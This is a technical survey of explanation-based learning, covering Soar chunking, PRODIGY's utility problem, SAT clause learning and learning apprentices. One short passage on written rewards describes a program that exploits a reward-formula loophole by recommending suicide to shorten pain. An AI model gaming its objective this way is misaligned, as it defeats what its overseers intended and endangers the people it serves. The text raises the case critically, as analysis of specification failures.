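Richard Keller, one of the three people who developed EBG, applied Mostow's approach to concepts instead of advice. His LEXCOP, which he apparently worked out only on paper, concerns symbolic integration. The concept is the set of problem states in which a given step is worth taking. A step is defined as worth taking if the problem is not yet solved, the step is applicable and leads to a solvable state, and every other step is inapplicable, leads to a dead end or is less efficient.

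A program has all the information it needs to apply this definition, but checking it may mean exploring a large tree of possible solutions, which is the work the learned concept was supposed to save. An expression in integration is non-operational because the check takes too long, whereas one in hearts is non-operational because the player cannot see a card. LEXCOP therefore used efficiency as its criterion and aimed to replace the definition with a pattern that a program could match directly against an integral.

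LEXCOP's transformations differ in their effect on meaning. Some preserve it, such as expanding a definition. Some narrow the concept by adding a condition or dropping an alternative, which gives a sufficient condition. Others widen it by dropping a condition or adding an alternative, which gives a necessary condition. Ellman used this distinction to explain why Mitchell's integration program LEX2 learns rules that are sufficient but not necessary. Its explanations contain no widening steps.

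All three programs treat operationality as a yes-or-no property. Keller's proposed successor, MetaLEX, would treat it as a matter of degree, because efficiency is one. MetaLEX would record how much processor time a program spends on each part of a concept description and rewrite the parts that take the longest. It would also test how often a simplified description wrongly includes or excludes a case, and accept the simplification if it made few errors.

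Suppose an exact test of whether a step is worth taking needs ten seconds. A simple pattern needs a hundredth of a second but misses one useful step in fifty, and each miss causes thirty seconds of extra search. The misses add an average of 0.6 seconds per useful step, so the pattern is still much faster overall. The result would change if a miss led to a wrong answer instead of a delay. The value of an approximation therefore depends on what the program is for, which a yes-or-no criterion does not take into account.

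MetaLEX was to have "contextual knowledge", which includes the task the whole system is meant to perform and the algorithm it uses. Keller thought this knowledge would let a program set its own learning tasks. By analyzing its algorithm, the program could find a place where a quick test would save work, describe the concept to be tested in non-operational terms, and then translate that description into operational terms. This would also help with what researchers called the wandering bottleneck, in which speeding up one part of a program through learning leaves another part as the slowest. MetaLEX could then formulate a new learning task for the second part, whereas a program with a fixed learning task would keep working on the first.

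Measured error rates describe only the problems on which the program collected them. A simplified test that rarely fails on textbook integrals may fail often on other kinds.

### A criterion that changes with the learner

DeJong and Mooney found two faults in a fixed list of permitted terms like the one in the box problem. The first is that Mitchell and colleagues gave no procedure for choosing the terms and did not specify how easy a term has to be. DeJong and Mooney wrote that specifying the criterion "is not itself operational".

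The second fault is that ease of evaluation belongs to a whole statement and not to one term in it. They compared two statements:

```
PROVABLE("2 + 2 = 4")
PROVABLE("Fermat's last theorem")
```

How hard the term PROVABLE is to check depends on the statement it is applied to. Some statements take a moment to prove, while others had still not been proved in 1986. A learner might keep PROVABLE in a rule because it was easy to check in the training example, then be unable to use the rule on the next case. Allowing only terms that are always easy to check would leave hardly any. Even VOLUME would be excluded, since the volume of an irregular solid can be hard to work out.

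They proposed deriving the criterion from the system's problem solver, so that a goal is operational if the system already has a schema for achieving it. The designer then doesn't have to list the operational goals, and the set of them grows as the system learns. In their example, a robot learns to assemble a small bench from two pieces. Before the lesson, the robot has to break "build a bench" down into grasping, lifting and turning. Afterwards it has a schema for the whole task, so a later explanation can include "build a bench" as a single step.

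This addresses the first fault better than the second. A schema for proving theorems would make "prove it" operational by their definition, but the system would be unable to prove some theorems. It would still need some estimate of how hard each case is, which is closer to what Keller had in mind. The two sides had more in common than the dispute implies, since Mitchell and colleagues already defined operationality relative to an agent. They disagreed about whether a designer can settle in advance what the agent finds easy. Later researchers went further and judged learned rules by their measured effect on running time.

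### From the advice taker to written rewards

The older proposal behind FOO is McCarthy's "advice taker" of 1959. McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve a program's behaviour by telling it things, without knowing how it worked inside. In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. From statements about where his car is and about walking and driving, the program should deduce that he should first walk to the car. Such a program would need no separate stage of operationalization, because it would reason from the advice itself whenever it had to act.

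Huberman's *The Advice Taker and GPS* (1965) described McCarthy's proposed program as one that "reasons verbally", and considered whether an existing program, the General Problem Solver, could handle problems in McCarthy's notation. *Heuristics for the blocks world* (1987), a note in McCarthy's computer files, recounts that Cordell Green tried general theorem proving on simple planning problems with toy blocks in 1969 and found it too slow. Nilsson and Fikes responded with STRIPS, which was faster because it used logic in a more restricted way. According to the note, this restriction reduced the program's generality, expressive power and ability to take advice. Explanation-based learning thus developed partly from a program that lacked some of what McCarthy wanted.

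Later work applied advice to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In 1996 Maclin and Shavlik let an observer watch such a program and offer suggestions at any time in a small programming language. Their system inserted each suggestion into the neural network that the program used to judge its actions, and further practice refined it. Good advice significantly increased the program's reward. The program could also correct a poor suggestion through experience, whereas an approximation in FOO's final rule stays there until a person notices it. However, the observer still had to supply advice that was already nearly operational.

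Yeh, Gervasio and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the Gap*, converted advice into imagined training examples in which someone has followed it. The learner practises on these examples and builds its own representation from them, so nobody has to write the advice in the learner's internal terms, which may be unlike anything a person would put into words.

Other systems translate an instruction into a score to maximize. A program can then carry out the instruction, but it may raise the score in ways the instruction's author would reject. *Backgammon AI*, a discussion of formulas for evaluating positions, gives the example of advice to reduce pain, scored by the pain's intensity and duration. People understand that both should go down. If a program can change the duration but cannot relieve severe pain, it may recommend suicide to shorten the pain, even if another term in the formula puts a high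 value on staying alive. *Backgammon AI* calls any formula with such a loophole a "suicide construction".

Language models have since taken over much of the translating. Eureka, a 2023 system from Nvidia and several universities, gives a language model a description of a task and the code of a simulated environment, and the model writes a reward function as a program. Eureka trains a simulated robot on each candidate and returns the results to the model, which writes improved versions. Its reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 per cent. Unlike FOO, Eureka did not need a user to choose among transformations. But people still had to write the measure of success that it used to select reward functions for each task.

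The researchers first used forward speed to measure how well a humanoid robot ran. When they replaced that measure with a person's written comments on how the robot moved, the new robot ran more slowly but more steadily, and most people who compared videos of the two preferred the new one. Speed was an approximation of running well, much as a low card is an approximation of a losing one.

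## Chunking: storing solved subproblems as rules

EBG needs someone to supply its goal concept, whereas Soar, a problem-solving system that John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell developed in the 1980s, sets its own learning tasks. When its rules do not settle what to do next, Soar treats the choice as a new problem, solves it, and stores the solution as a rule. Its designers called this process *chunking*, a term that Ellman traced to George Miller's psychological studies of the 1950s.

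### From an impasse to a rule

Soar keeps facts about the current situation and its goals in *working memory*, and if-then rules in long-term memory. It treats every task as a search through a *problem space*, a set of possible states and the operators that turn one state into another.

Each decision has two phases. In the first, every rule that matches working memory fires, and some of these rules add preferences, such as "this operator is better than that one". In the second, Soar tallies the preferences and acts if they favour a single choice. Otherwise, it reaches an *impasse*. In a tie impasse, for example, several operators look equally good. In a no-change impasse, Soar has chosen an operator but has no rule for carrying it out.

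Soar responds to an impasse by creating a subgoal with its own problem space. Work on the subgoal can lead to further impasses, so subgoals can stack up. Learning then takes five steps:

1. A rule firing in the subgoal adds a fact to the situation outside it, such as a preference that breaks the tie. This fact is the *result*.
2. Soar looks up which facts satisfied the conditions of that rule.
3. If one of those facts arose inside the subgoal, Soar goes back to the rule that produced it and repeats the process.
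4. The trace stops at facts from outside the subgoal. These become the conditions of a new rule, the *chunk*, and the result becomes its action.
5. Soar replaces the names of particular objects with variables and adds the chunk to long-term memory.

When a similar situation comes up again, the chunk fires in the first phase, so there is no impasse. An earlier version skipped the trace and used every outside fact that any rule had tested during the subgoal, including facts that mattered only on dead ends.

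### Placing the blank

In the 8-puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one empty cell. Soar's designers used a problem that starts from this position:

```
2 3 1
_ 8 4
7 6 5
```

In the goal position, the blank is in the centre and the tiles run clockwise around the edge from 1 to 8, starting in the upper left corner.

The designers gave Soar abstract operators such as "place the blank" and "place tile 1", each of which moves one item to its final cell. Soar starts with the blank and reaches an impasse because no rule carries out "place the blank". The impasse creates a subgoal, in which Soar considers ordinary moves. The 2 can slide down, the 7 can slide up, or the 8 can slide left, and Soar has no basis for choosing among them. This tie creates a second subgoal, to evaluate the leftward move. Soar has no rule for that either, so it tries the move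 in a third subgoal. The blank lands in the centre, where the goal requires it, which resolves the impasses in turn.

The tie produces a chunk whose result is a preference for sliding the 8 left. Tracing the dependencies by hand leads back to a few facts: the task is to place the blank, the blank belongs in the centre, and this move slides a tile out of the centre and into the blank's present cell. In words, the chunk is roughly:

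*If the task is to place the blank, and a move would slide a tile out of the cell where the blank belongs and into the cell where the blank is now, prefer that move.*

The chunk leaves out the tile's number because no rule tested it. If the board description treats cells as objects linked to their neighbours, the chunk has variables in place of specific cells, so it also applies when the blank starts at the middle of the top, right or bottom edge.

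Placing tile 1 takes longer. If the blank is in the centre and the tile is in the upper right corner, eight moves can bring the tile to the upper left and return the blank to the centre. Soar learned a set of chunks that guide such a sequence whatever the other cells contain. The same chunks work from the lower left corner, which mirrors the upper right across the board's diagonal. They therefore apply to many boards Soar has not encountered.

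### Three ways to store a solution

STRIPS, the robot planner of 1972, stored whole plans. Each of its operators has a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. The earlier plan, in which the robot goes from Room 1 to Room 2 and pushes a box back, has two steps:

| Step | Facts it needs | Facts it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the door to Room 2 | The robot is in Room 1; the door connects the rooms | The robot is in Room 2 |
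| Push the box through the door to Room 1 | The robot is in Room 2 (from the step above); the box is in Room 2; the door connects the rooms | The robot and the box are in Room 1 |

STRIPS recorded these dependencies in a triangle table. To generalize the plan, it replaced every constant with a separate variable and reran the original proofs that each step's precondition held. The proofs forced some variables to be equal, such as the room the robot enters and the room the object is in, but left the final room unconstrained.

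STRIPS stored the table instead of combining the steps into one operator. It still had to apply the steps one at a time, but it could use part of a plan. If the robot is already in the room with the box, for example, the second step is enough. A macro-operator of this kind gives the conditions under which a sequence will work, but no reason to prefer that sequence to another that also works.

LEX2, the integration program, learned when a step was worth taking. Its goal concept was explicit and simpler than the one in Keller's LEXCOP. Under this concept, a step is useful if it leads from an unsolved state to a solvable one. A state is solvable if some further step solves it or leads to another solvable state.

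LEX2 applied this definition to the integral of 7x². It had solved the integral by moving the 7 outside and applying the power rule. It had also tried rewriting x² as x · x, which was not on the path to the solution. LEX2 took moving the 7 outside as a positive example and proved the move useful. The original state was unsolved because it contained an integral sign, and the next state was solvable because the power rule removed that sign. Regression through both steps then gave the condition described earlier, a constant times x to any power except −1.

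Mitchell and colleagues divided this proof into an upper part about search in general and a lower part about calculus. STRIPS and similar programs carry out only the lower part, because their goal concept is always the set of states from which a given sequence of operators reaches a state with the desired property. LEX2's explicit definition of "useful" is easier to change. A programmer could rewrite it so that LEX2 learns only steps on the minimum-cost path, without changing the learning procedure. According to Ellman, nobody seems to have implemented that change, and it would have made the proofs much larger, since showing that a path has minimum cost requires reasoning about the entire search tree.

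LEX2 could also extend its vocabulary by defining a new term when its language had none for a condition it had derived. It once defined odd integers this way.

Soar has no such definition of usefulness. What it learns depends on the subgoal and on the rules that recognize success in it.

| | STRIPS | LEX2 | Soar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion for learning | A finished plan | A solved integral | Any result returned from a subgoal |
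| Goal concept | Implicit: states where this sequence reaches the goal | Explicit: states where this step is useful | Implicit: situations where this subgoal gives this result |
| What it stores | A generalized table of steps | A condition for trying a step | An if-then rule |

### How chunking relates to EBG

Rosenbloom and Laird developed chunking independently of EBG. In *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar* (1986), they described it as "similar to but not the same as" EBG. The main parts of the two methods correspond closely. The subgoal acts as the goal concept, the rules available in the subgoal as the domain theory, and the situation at the impasse as the training example. The trace from the result back to its sources is the explanation. A condition is operational if it tests a fact from outside the subgoal.

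Chunking differs from EBG in two main ways. Soar gets its explanation as a by-product of solving the problem, whereas EBG constructs one in order to learn. Early chunking also generalized from the facts that had matched, without looking at the variables in the rules. It replaced each object with the same variable wherever the object appeared, and variables for different objects had to match different objects. Ordinary values such as numbers stayed fixed. Soar's designers claimed that this would never produce an overgeneral rule, though it would sometimes produce one that was too specific. With the STRIPS plan, for example, the method would require the box to end up in the room where the robot started.

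Ellman asked why Soar didn't retrieve the rules themselves and analyze them as EGGS does, and guessed that the rules were too hard to analyze in the language Soar used. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) later described a version that did this, replacing the recorded facts with the rules behind them and applying a regression algorithm inspired by EGGS.

The current method, explanation-based behavior summarization, also works from the rules. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, part of Soar's documentation, explains that Soar now records the variables and tests in each rule that fires, as well as the facts the rule matched. Soar treats variables in different rules as the same object only if the rules are linked, meaning that one adds a fact the other tests. Variables that merely happened to have the same value stay separate. A value stays fixed if either linked rule requires that exact value. Soar also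 collects restrictions such as "less than" and adds them to the chunk.

The documentation illustrates the difference with column subtraction. An older version learned a rule that gives the answer 3 for a column with 0 above 7, but only when the next top digit to the left is 0 and the one after that is 5. The new rule covers any column whose top digit is smaller than its bottom digit, where the next top digit is 0 and the one after that is at least 1. The old method would need a separate rule for each of the 405 combinations this covers (45 pairs of digits in the column, times nine digits to borrow from). Over the whole task, the same program learned 1,263 rules with the old method and 8 with the new one.

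### Chunks that are too general

In the documentation, a chunk is correct if it produces exactly the results that the original problem solving would have produced. A chunk can be incorrect if its subgoal relied on the absence of a fact.

Suppose a robot has two rules for choosing a door. Inside a subgoal, one marks locked doors as blocked, and the other prefers an unmarked door that leads to the target room. The robot first uses these rules on an unlocked door. Soar can trace the preference back to the fact that the door leads to the target room, but it cannot trace the missing mark, because no rule produced it. The resulting chunk prefers any door that leads to the target room, including a locked one.

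The fault arises when a rule tests for the absence of something that would exist only inside the subgoal, because Soar ignores that test when it builds the chunk. If the second rule instead tested directly that the door was not locked, the test would concern an object outside the subgoal, and Soar would keep it as a condition of the chunk.

The order in which Soar tries operators can cause a similar error. For example, a program might diagnose a dark lamp by checking the plug and the switch, and blame the bulb only after ruling those out. Its conclusion is sound because of the earlier checks. But if the rules for blaming the bulb don't mention those checks, the chunk won't either, and the program may later blame the bulb of an unplugged lamp. The older view in the Soar project was that preferences should affect only the speed of a search, not the correctness of its result. In practice, programmers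 do write preferences that affect correctness, so Soar now has an option to trace them too. This option makes chunks more specific and is off by default.

### Claims for a general mechanism

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) presented chunking as a general learning mechanism in *Chunking in Soar*. They had already shown that it could learn search strategies and ways of carrying out operators in puzzles and expert-system tasks, and in this paper they showed that it could also learn macro-operators for the 8-puzzle.

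Soar's developers argued that chunking is general because of Soar's uniform design. Every decision can lead to a subgoal, and every subgoal can produce a chunk, so learning can improve any decision. LEX2, by contrast, learned which operator to apply to a state but not which state to work on next, a limitation that led to the "wandering bottleneck". Ellman accepted that Soar might avoid this problem, but thought only more practical experience could show whether it did.

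Later work has narrowed the claim. Rosenbloom and others extended chunking to memorizing new facts, but *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes present-day Soar as having separate long-term memories for facts and for past experiences. Chunking is now one of several learning mechanisms in Soar, and its role is to create new rules.

Chunking was also a theory of human practice. Newell and Rosenbloom argued in 1981 that practice follows a power law, so each doubling of the number of trials cuts the time for a task by about the same percentage. Rosenbloom simulated an experiment in which people see a pattern of ten lights and press the matching keys. The program learned chunks for small groups of lights and combined them into larger ones. If the patterns are random, a particular pattern of two lights appears in about one trial in four, and a particular pattern of all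 ten in about one in a thousand. Small chunks therefore form early and help often, while large ones form late and rarely help, so improvement slows. The simulated times roughly followed a power law.

This is modest support, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort also found that an exponential curve usually fits individual learners better than a power law does, and that averaging over people can make the data look like a power law.

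The evidence that chunking made Soar itself faster had a different weakness. Soar's designers counted decisions, and chunking did reduce the number. But each chunk adds a rule to match before every decision, and Ellman pointed out that decisions might therefore take longer.

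## When learned rules cost more than they save

Ellman's doubt about Soar applies to any program that learns rules to run faster, because checking a rule takes time even when the rule is irrelevant. Minton measured this checking time in the planning program PRODIGY and found that learned rules could slow the program down. Researchers call this the *utility problem*.

### The value of a rule

Minton argued that a list of permitted terms cannot guarantee that a learned rule will help, because the list takes no account of the cost of using the rule. He proposed to replace the operationality criterion with a quantity that a program can measure:

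utility = (average savings × frequency of application) − average match cost

The savings are the search time the rule avoids when it applies. The frequency is the share of checks in which its conditions hold, and the match cost is the time one check takes.

A correct rule can have negative utility. Suppose a planner assigns drill bits to jobs in a workshop, and each bit lasts for one hole. The planner has learned to reject a bit if it is the only one that fits another waiting job. The rule is correct because using the bit now would make the other job impossible. But with 25 other jobs and 39 other bits, one check can take 975 comparisons. The first row of the table gives plausible figures for this rule, and the other rows change one figure each.

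| Case | Saved when the rule applies | Applies | Cost of a check | Utility per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule as learned | 200 ms | 1 time in 20 | 15 ms | −5 ms |
| Bits are scarcer | 200 ms | 1 time in 10 | 15 ms | +5 ms |
| Simpler conditions | 200 ms | 1 time in 20 | 4 ms | +6 ms |

Over a thousand decisions, the original rule adds five seconds. The second row shows that the rule's value depends on the mix of problems the planner is given, which nobody can determine from the rule alone.

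### Minton's experiments with PRODIGY

PRODIGY plans mainly by working backwards from its goal. It picks an action that would achieve the goal, then actions that would make the first one possible. Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995), in *Integrating Planning and Learning*, use a drill press as an example. To drill a hole, the press must hold a twist drill, and the part must already have a small spot to guide it. Making the spot takes a different bit, and the press holds only one at a time, so a planner that mounts the twist drill first will have to take it out again.

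The learning component, PRODIGY/EBL, explains episodes like this and turns them into rules about what to do at a decision. Zito-Wolf lists four kinds of episode:

| What the program explains | Rule it learns |
|---|---|
| A choice that succeeded | Prefer this choice |
| A choice that failed | Reject this choice |
| A choice that undid something already achieved | Prefer an alternative |
| A choice that was the only one not to fail | Select this choice |

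The decision can be about which partial plan to extend, which goal to pursue, which action to use or which objects to apply it to. PRODIGY/EBL then simplifies each rule's conditions so that they take less time to check, a step Minton called compression. As it solves more problems, it adds up the time spent checking the rule and the time the rule saves, and it discards the rule if checking takes more time than the rule saves. PRODIGY/EBL typically kept about one rule in five.

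Minton tested the program on several hundred randomly generated problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs on machines. In each domain, the program learned rules from selected training problems, evaluated them in a settling phase without learning more, and then solved test problems of increasing size. PRODIGY was two to three times as fast with its learned rules as without them, which was close to its speed with hand-written rules. The learned rules also beat stored macro-operators in two of the three domains. Both the compression and the utility checks were critical to these gains.

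Most of the useful rules came from failed choices and from goals that interfered with each other, and few came from successes. Zito-Wolf was cautious about concluding that failures are better to learn from. PRODIGY/EBL could learn from a success only if it solved the whole problem, but had fewer restrictions on learning from failures. Minton's book also doesn't report how many rules of each type the program generated before it discarded most of them, so successes may have produced fewer rules rather than worse ones.

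Zito-Wolf also expected the speed-up to grow with the depth of the search. If a rule cuts the options at each decision from three to two, a search ten decisions deep has 1,024 paths instead of 59,049. Minton's results showed a consistent gain, but not clearly a growing one. The domains were also simple, and Minton had ordered the training problems from easy to hard because the program learned better rules from easy ones. A program in real use would not always get its problems in that order.

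### Recursive explanations

Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, traced the results to the structure of the proofs. A proof is recursive if it establishes a statement by way of another statement of the same kind. The usual definition of one block being above another produces such proofs:

ON(x, y) → ABOVE(x, y)

ON(x, z) ∧ ABOVE(z, y) → ABOVE(x, y)

If two blocks lie between x and y, the proof uses the second rule twice, and generalizing the proof gives a rule for exactly two intermediate blocks. Three intermediate blocks need another rule with one more condition. The program therefore accumulates many rules that each rarely apply, and it has to check them all. By contrast, an attempt to pick up a block while the robot's hand is full fails for the same reason however high the towers are, so one short rule covers every case.

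Etzioni's central claim was that PRODIGY/EBL depends on finding nonrecursive explanations. Explanations of failure tend to be nonrecursive and explanations of success recursive, which would account for Minton's finding about failures, at least in the domains he used.

Whether a proof is recursive can depend on how the problem is encoded. If the description of the blocks listed every pair in which one block is above another, the proof would take one step and a single rule would cover towers of any height, even though the blocks and the legal moves would be the same. Small changes to the encoding can therefore reverse the effect of learning. For example, in Etzioni's AB-WORLD, a variant of the blocks world, the rules that PRODIGY/EBL learned made the planner slower. Minton's gains thus depend partly on how he described his three domains.

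Etzioni also built STATIC, a program that looks for nonrecursive explanations in a domain's definition, without training examples. It matched PRODIGY/EBL in all three of Minton's domains. Etzioni (1991) reported that STATIC acquired its rules 26 to 77 times faster and produced up to three times the speed-up. In these domains, a program could find useful rules without examples, though examples can still show which problems are common.

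### Testing rules statistically

*COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) attributed the utility problem to the way PRODIGY/EBL estimated utility. PRODIGY/EBL measured a rule's savings on the single example that produced it, then assumed the same savings every time the rule applied. It also treated rules as independent. If two rules each take 10 milliseconds to evaluate and each would avoid the same 15 milliseconds of search, either one alone saves 5 milliseconds, but using both adds 5. Gratch and DeJong found that such errors could leave the planner up to ten times slower than it was before learning.

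Their program, COMPOSER, tests new rules before adopting them. While solving a problem, it checks each candidate rule's conditions but doesn't apply the rule. Afterwards it works out how much search time the rule would have saved and subtracts the time spent checking its conditions. This gives one measurement per rule per problem, and the candidates cannot distort each other's measurements because none of them has affected the search.

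COMPOSER adopts a rule only when the measurements show a benefit with a chosen level of confidence. If x is the average gain over n problems and V² is the variance of the gains, the test is passed when

n > a² × V² / x²

where a is about 1.64 for 90 per cent confidence. A rule that gains 10 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30, needs about 25 problems. If the average gain is only 5 milliseconds, it needs about 98. After adopting the best rule that passes, COMPOSER throws away its measurements of the remaining candidates, because their value may be different now that the planner has changed. It drops any candidate that is significantly harmful.

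Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with four other ways of choosing rules in three domains, with 100 training and 100 test problems in each of eight trials. They report that COMPOSER did best in every domain. In BIN-WORLD, where both Minton's and Etzioni's criteria had led to harmful rules, COMPOSER correctly adopted none. This result counts against the idea that nonrecursive rules help regardless of the mix of problems. A competing method with stricter statistical guarantees, based on PALO, adopted no rules in any domain within the 100 training problems.

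COMPOSER could not properly evaluate preference rules in two of the comparison's domains, so Gratch and DeJong switched these rules off for every system there, after checking that PRODIGY/EBL did better without them. COMPOSER also learns slowly, because it spends time checking candidate rules during training and gets no benefit from them until it adopts them.

*Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, by Holder and Chaudhry, tried a less demanding approach. Their program kept every rule it learned, and they tracked the effort it needed to solve a separate set of problems. In most of their tests, this effort soon fell below its starting level, then rose again as more rules accumulated. The lowest point came after fewer than five training problems, so a program could stop learning there. But they had no theory to predict where that point would fall, and finding it by experiment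 requires a representative set of problems, as COMPOSER does. They compared the pattern to overfitting, in which a program that learns from examples also learns accidental features of its data.

### Expensive chunks

Choosing rules carefully is one remedy. Another, which became the main approach in Soar, is to limit the work needed to check them. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) showed that chunking could reduce the number of steps Soar took and still severely increase its total running time, because some chunks took so much work to match.

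Finding a route through a grid of streets shows how a learned rule can take more work than it saves. Suppose Soar has good advice about which way to turn and finds a ten-block route in ten steps. The rule it learns, called a chunk, records that the first junction connects to a second, the second to a third, and so on to the destination, but leaves out the advice about turning. To match the chunk, Soar may have to consider every sequence of ten connected junctions. With four streets at each junction, there are about a million such sequences, so the match can take far longer than the original search.

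Tambe and colleagues addressed this by restricting the language in which Soar describes a situation, so that matching each chunk takes a bounded amount of computation. For instance, a junction could have one northern neighbour and one eastern neighbour instead of a list of neighbours. Matching a chunk for "north, north, east, east" then means checking only one sequence. But the chunk covers only that one of the 256 possible sequences of four directions, so Soar may need many more chunks to cover the same routes.

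Later researchers tried to keep the richer language. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes a version of Soar's learning method whose rules provably take no more computation to use than the problem solving they replace. This guarantee applies to each rule separately, so a program with very many rules can still be slow even if each one takes little computation.

Soar finds matching rules with an algorithm called Rete, which stores partial matches so that it doesn't have to start again whenever a fact changes. Even with the best earlier versions, matching time grew in proportion to the number of rules. Doorenbos's *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* describes shortcuts that remove much of this growth. For example, if a rule needs an open door and a red block, the algorithm can ignore red blocks for that rule while no door is open, because no match is possible. With these shortcuts,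 five of seven test systems learned more than 100,000 rules without a significant rise in matching time.

This is strong evidence that a large rule set need not be slow, but a single rule can still be slow to match. *CORGI* (2025) gives the example of a rule that applies to any five of 100 objects and so has ten billion matches, too many for a program to store. The paper proposes a matching method with a quadratic bound on the resources it uses.

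### Learning from failure in satisfiability solvers

Programs called satisfiability (SAT) solvers now both match rules with little computation and discard poor ones. A SAT solver tries to assign true or false to each of a set of statements to satisfy a list of constraints. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuits and software, and some package managers use them to work out which programs can be installed together. Each constraint is a *clause*, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold.

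Suppose package C requires D, packages A and D together require E, and D conflicts with E:

```
NOT C ∨ D
NOT A ∨ NOT D ∨ E
NOT D ∨ NOT E
```

The solver tries installing A, then an unrelated package B, then C. C requires D, and A and D together require E, which conflicts with D. In *conflict-driven clause learning*, the solver works backwards from the conflict and finds that A and D are enough to cause it. It adds the clause NOT A ∨ NOT D, returns to the point where it had chosen only A, and concludes that it cannot install D or, therefore, C. The explanation leaves out B, as it left out the colour of the box in the stacking example.

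The solver could have traced D back to C and learned NOT A ∨ NOT C. It stops at D because D is the nearest single consequence of its latest choice that accounts for the conflict. The clause about D is also more useful, since it rules out every other package that requires D. DeJong and Mooney's shorter proofs gave broader rules for the same reason.

Clause learning has its own origins in work on backtracking and constraint problems, including Stallman and Sussman's 1977 circuit-analysis program. But *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* counts Rina Dechter's 1990 work on learning in constraint problems as a use of explanation-based learning. The solver GRASP, which Marques-Silva and Sakallah presented in 1996, made clause learning central to SAT solving.

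Solvers soon ran into the utility problem, because they can learn thousands of clauses a second and spend most of their time working out what the clauses imply. The solver Chaff (2001) reduced the work each clause required by watching only two of its alternatives. As long as neither is false, the clause cannot force a conclusion, so the solver doesn't need to check it. Solvers also delete clauses. In 2009 Audemard and Simon proposed scoring a clause by the number of separate decisions its parts depended on when the solver learned it. The clause about A and D scores 2, because A was one decision and D followed from another. Clauses with low scores tend to be useful. CaDiCaL, a solver described by Armin Biere and colleagues in 2024, keeps clauses with a score of 2 or less, gives those with a score up to 6 more time to be useful, and regularly deletes most of the others that it hasn't used recently.

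Clause learning in SAT solvers closely resembles PRODIGY/EBL. Both explain a failure, keep only the conditions that caused it, and discard what isn't useful enough to keep. PRODIGY/EBL estimated the time that each rule saved, whereas a solver relies on a score and a record of recent use, because timing every clause would take too long. In 2019, Soos, Kulkarni and Meel instead used finished proofs to find out which clauses had mattered, and trained a program to predict which ones to keep.

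The generalization is also narrower. The learned clause concerns packages A and D and has no variables that could stand for other packages, so it covers many combinations within one problem but usually has no use in another. Without such variables, solvers also avoid expensive chunks, because there are no objects to match and the time needed to check a clause grows only with its length.

The potential gain from learning is much larger than the factor of two or three in Minton's experiments. For some families of problems, a solver that learns clauses and restarts its search can find proofs exponentially shorter than any plain backtracking could produce. These results depend on the solver making good choices, and no known deletion policy guarantees that it will keep the clauses it needs.

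## Systems that learn by watching an expert work

PRODIGY and Soar learned mostly from problems they had solved themselves, but a program can also learn by explaining a solution that somebody else found. DeJong and Mooney argued that understanding another person's solution is far easier than producing one, so a program that watches can use a simpler planner and still learn to solve harder problems.

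They imagined a program with a fair knowledge of physics and the goal of turning electricity into light. Working alone, it would face a search as large as Edison's, and it might end up with a neon tube instead of a light bulb. The hint "try tungsten" makes the bulb much easier to find and the neon tube less likely. If the program watches an expert make a bulb, it only has to work out what each step contributed, and perhaps fill in a step it didn't see.

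Learning by watching also looked promising for building *expert systems*, programs that solve specialist problems with rules taken from experts. Collecting the rules was the slow part, because experts had to put into words things they normally just did. If a program watched them work instead, they wouldn't have to explain anything or know how the program worked.

### Learning apprentices

A *learning apprentice* is a program that helps a person with a task and learns from the steps the person contributes. It suggests a next step, and if it has no suggestion or the person rejects it, the person does the step by hand. The program then explains why that step works, generalizes the explanation and keeps the result as a rule for making later suggestions. Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins, in *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, traced the idea to Mitchell's 1983 lecture and quoted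 a definition in which such a program learns from its users "through their normal use of the system". The program therefore gets its examples when it lacks the knowledge to suggest a step or the user disagrees with it, and nobody has to stop work to prepare them.

Two apprentice systems appeared at the 1985 conference that Dietterich and colleagues reviewed. One was for the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system that the oil-services company Schlumberger used to interpret measurements from wells. When the Advisor reached a wrong conclusion, the apprentice looked for the faulty rule by checking why each rule was in the system. It ruled out any rule that was true by definition, and it considered a rule with theoretical support only if it found no other possible error. For a rule of thumb, it checked whether the conditions that justified the rule still held. Once it found the faulty rule, it either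 dismissed the case as a statistical outlier or opened an editor so the expert could rewrite the rule.

### Three NOR gates

The other apprentice, *LEAP* (Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, 1985), was a program that assisted designers of computer chips and wrote its own rules. A designer starts with a description of what a module has to compute, then breaks the module into smaller ones until each is an existing part.

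Take a module with four inputs, a, b, c and d, that must compute (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d). The obvious design sends a and b to one OR gate, c and d to another, and both results to an AND gate. Suppose the designer rejects it and uses three NOR gates. A NOR gate gives "true" only when both its inputs are false. The designer's circuit is NOR(NOR(a, b), NOR(c, d)), and it is not obvious at a glance that it does the same job. LEAP's domain theory contains the laws of logic that it needs to prove this:

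| Expression | Reason |
|---|---|
| NOR(NOR(a, b), NOR(c, d)) | The designer's circuit |
| NOT(NOT(a ∨ b) ∨ NOT(c ∨ d)) | Definition of NOR |
| NOT NOT(a ∨ b) ∧ NOT NOT(c ∨ d) | "Neither x nor y" means "not x and not y" |
| (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d) | Two NOTs cancel out |

Generalizing this proof gives a rule that any module computing (p ∨ q) ∧ (r ∨ s) can be broken down into NOR(NOR(p, q), NOR(r, s)). Here p, q, r and s can be any true-or-false signals, including the outputs of other circuits. The rule has the same structure as the proof, so a module that combines three such pairs needs another rule and another example.

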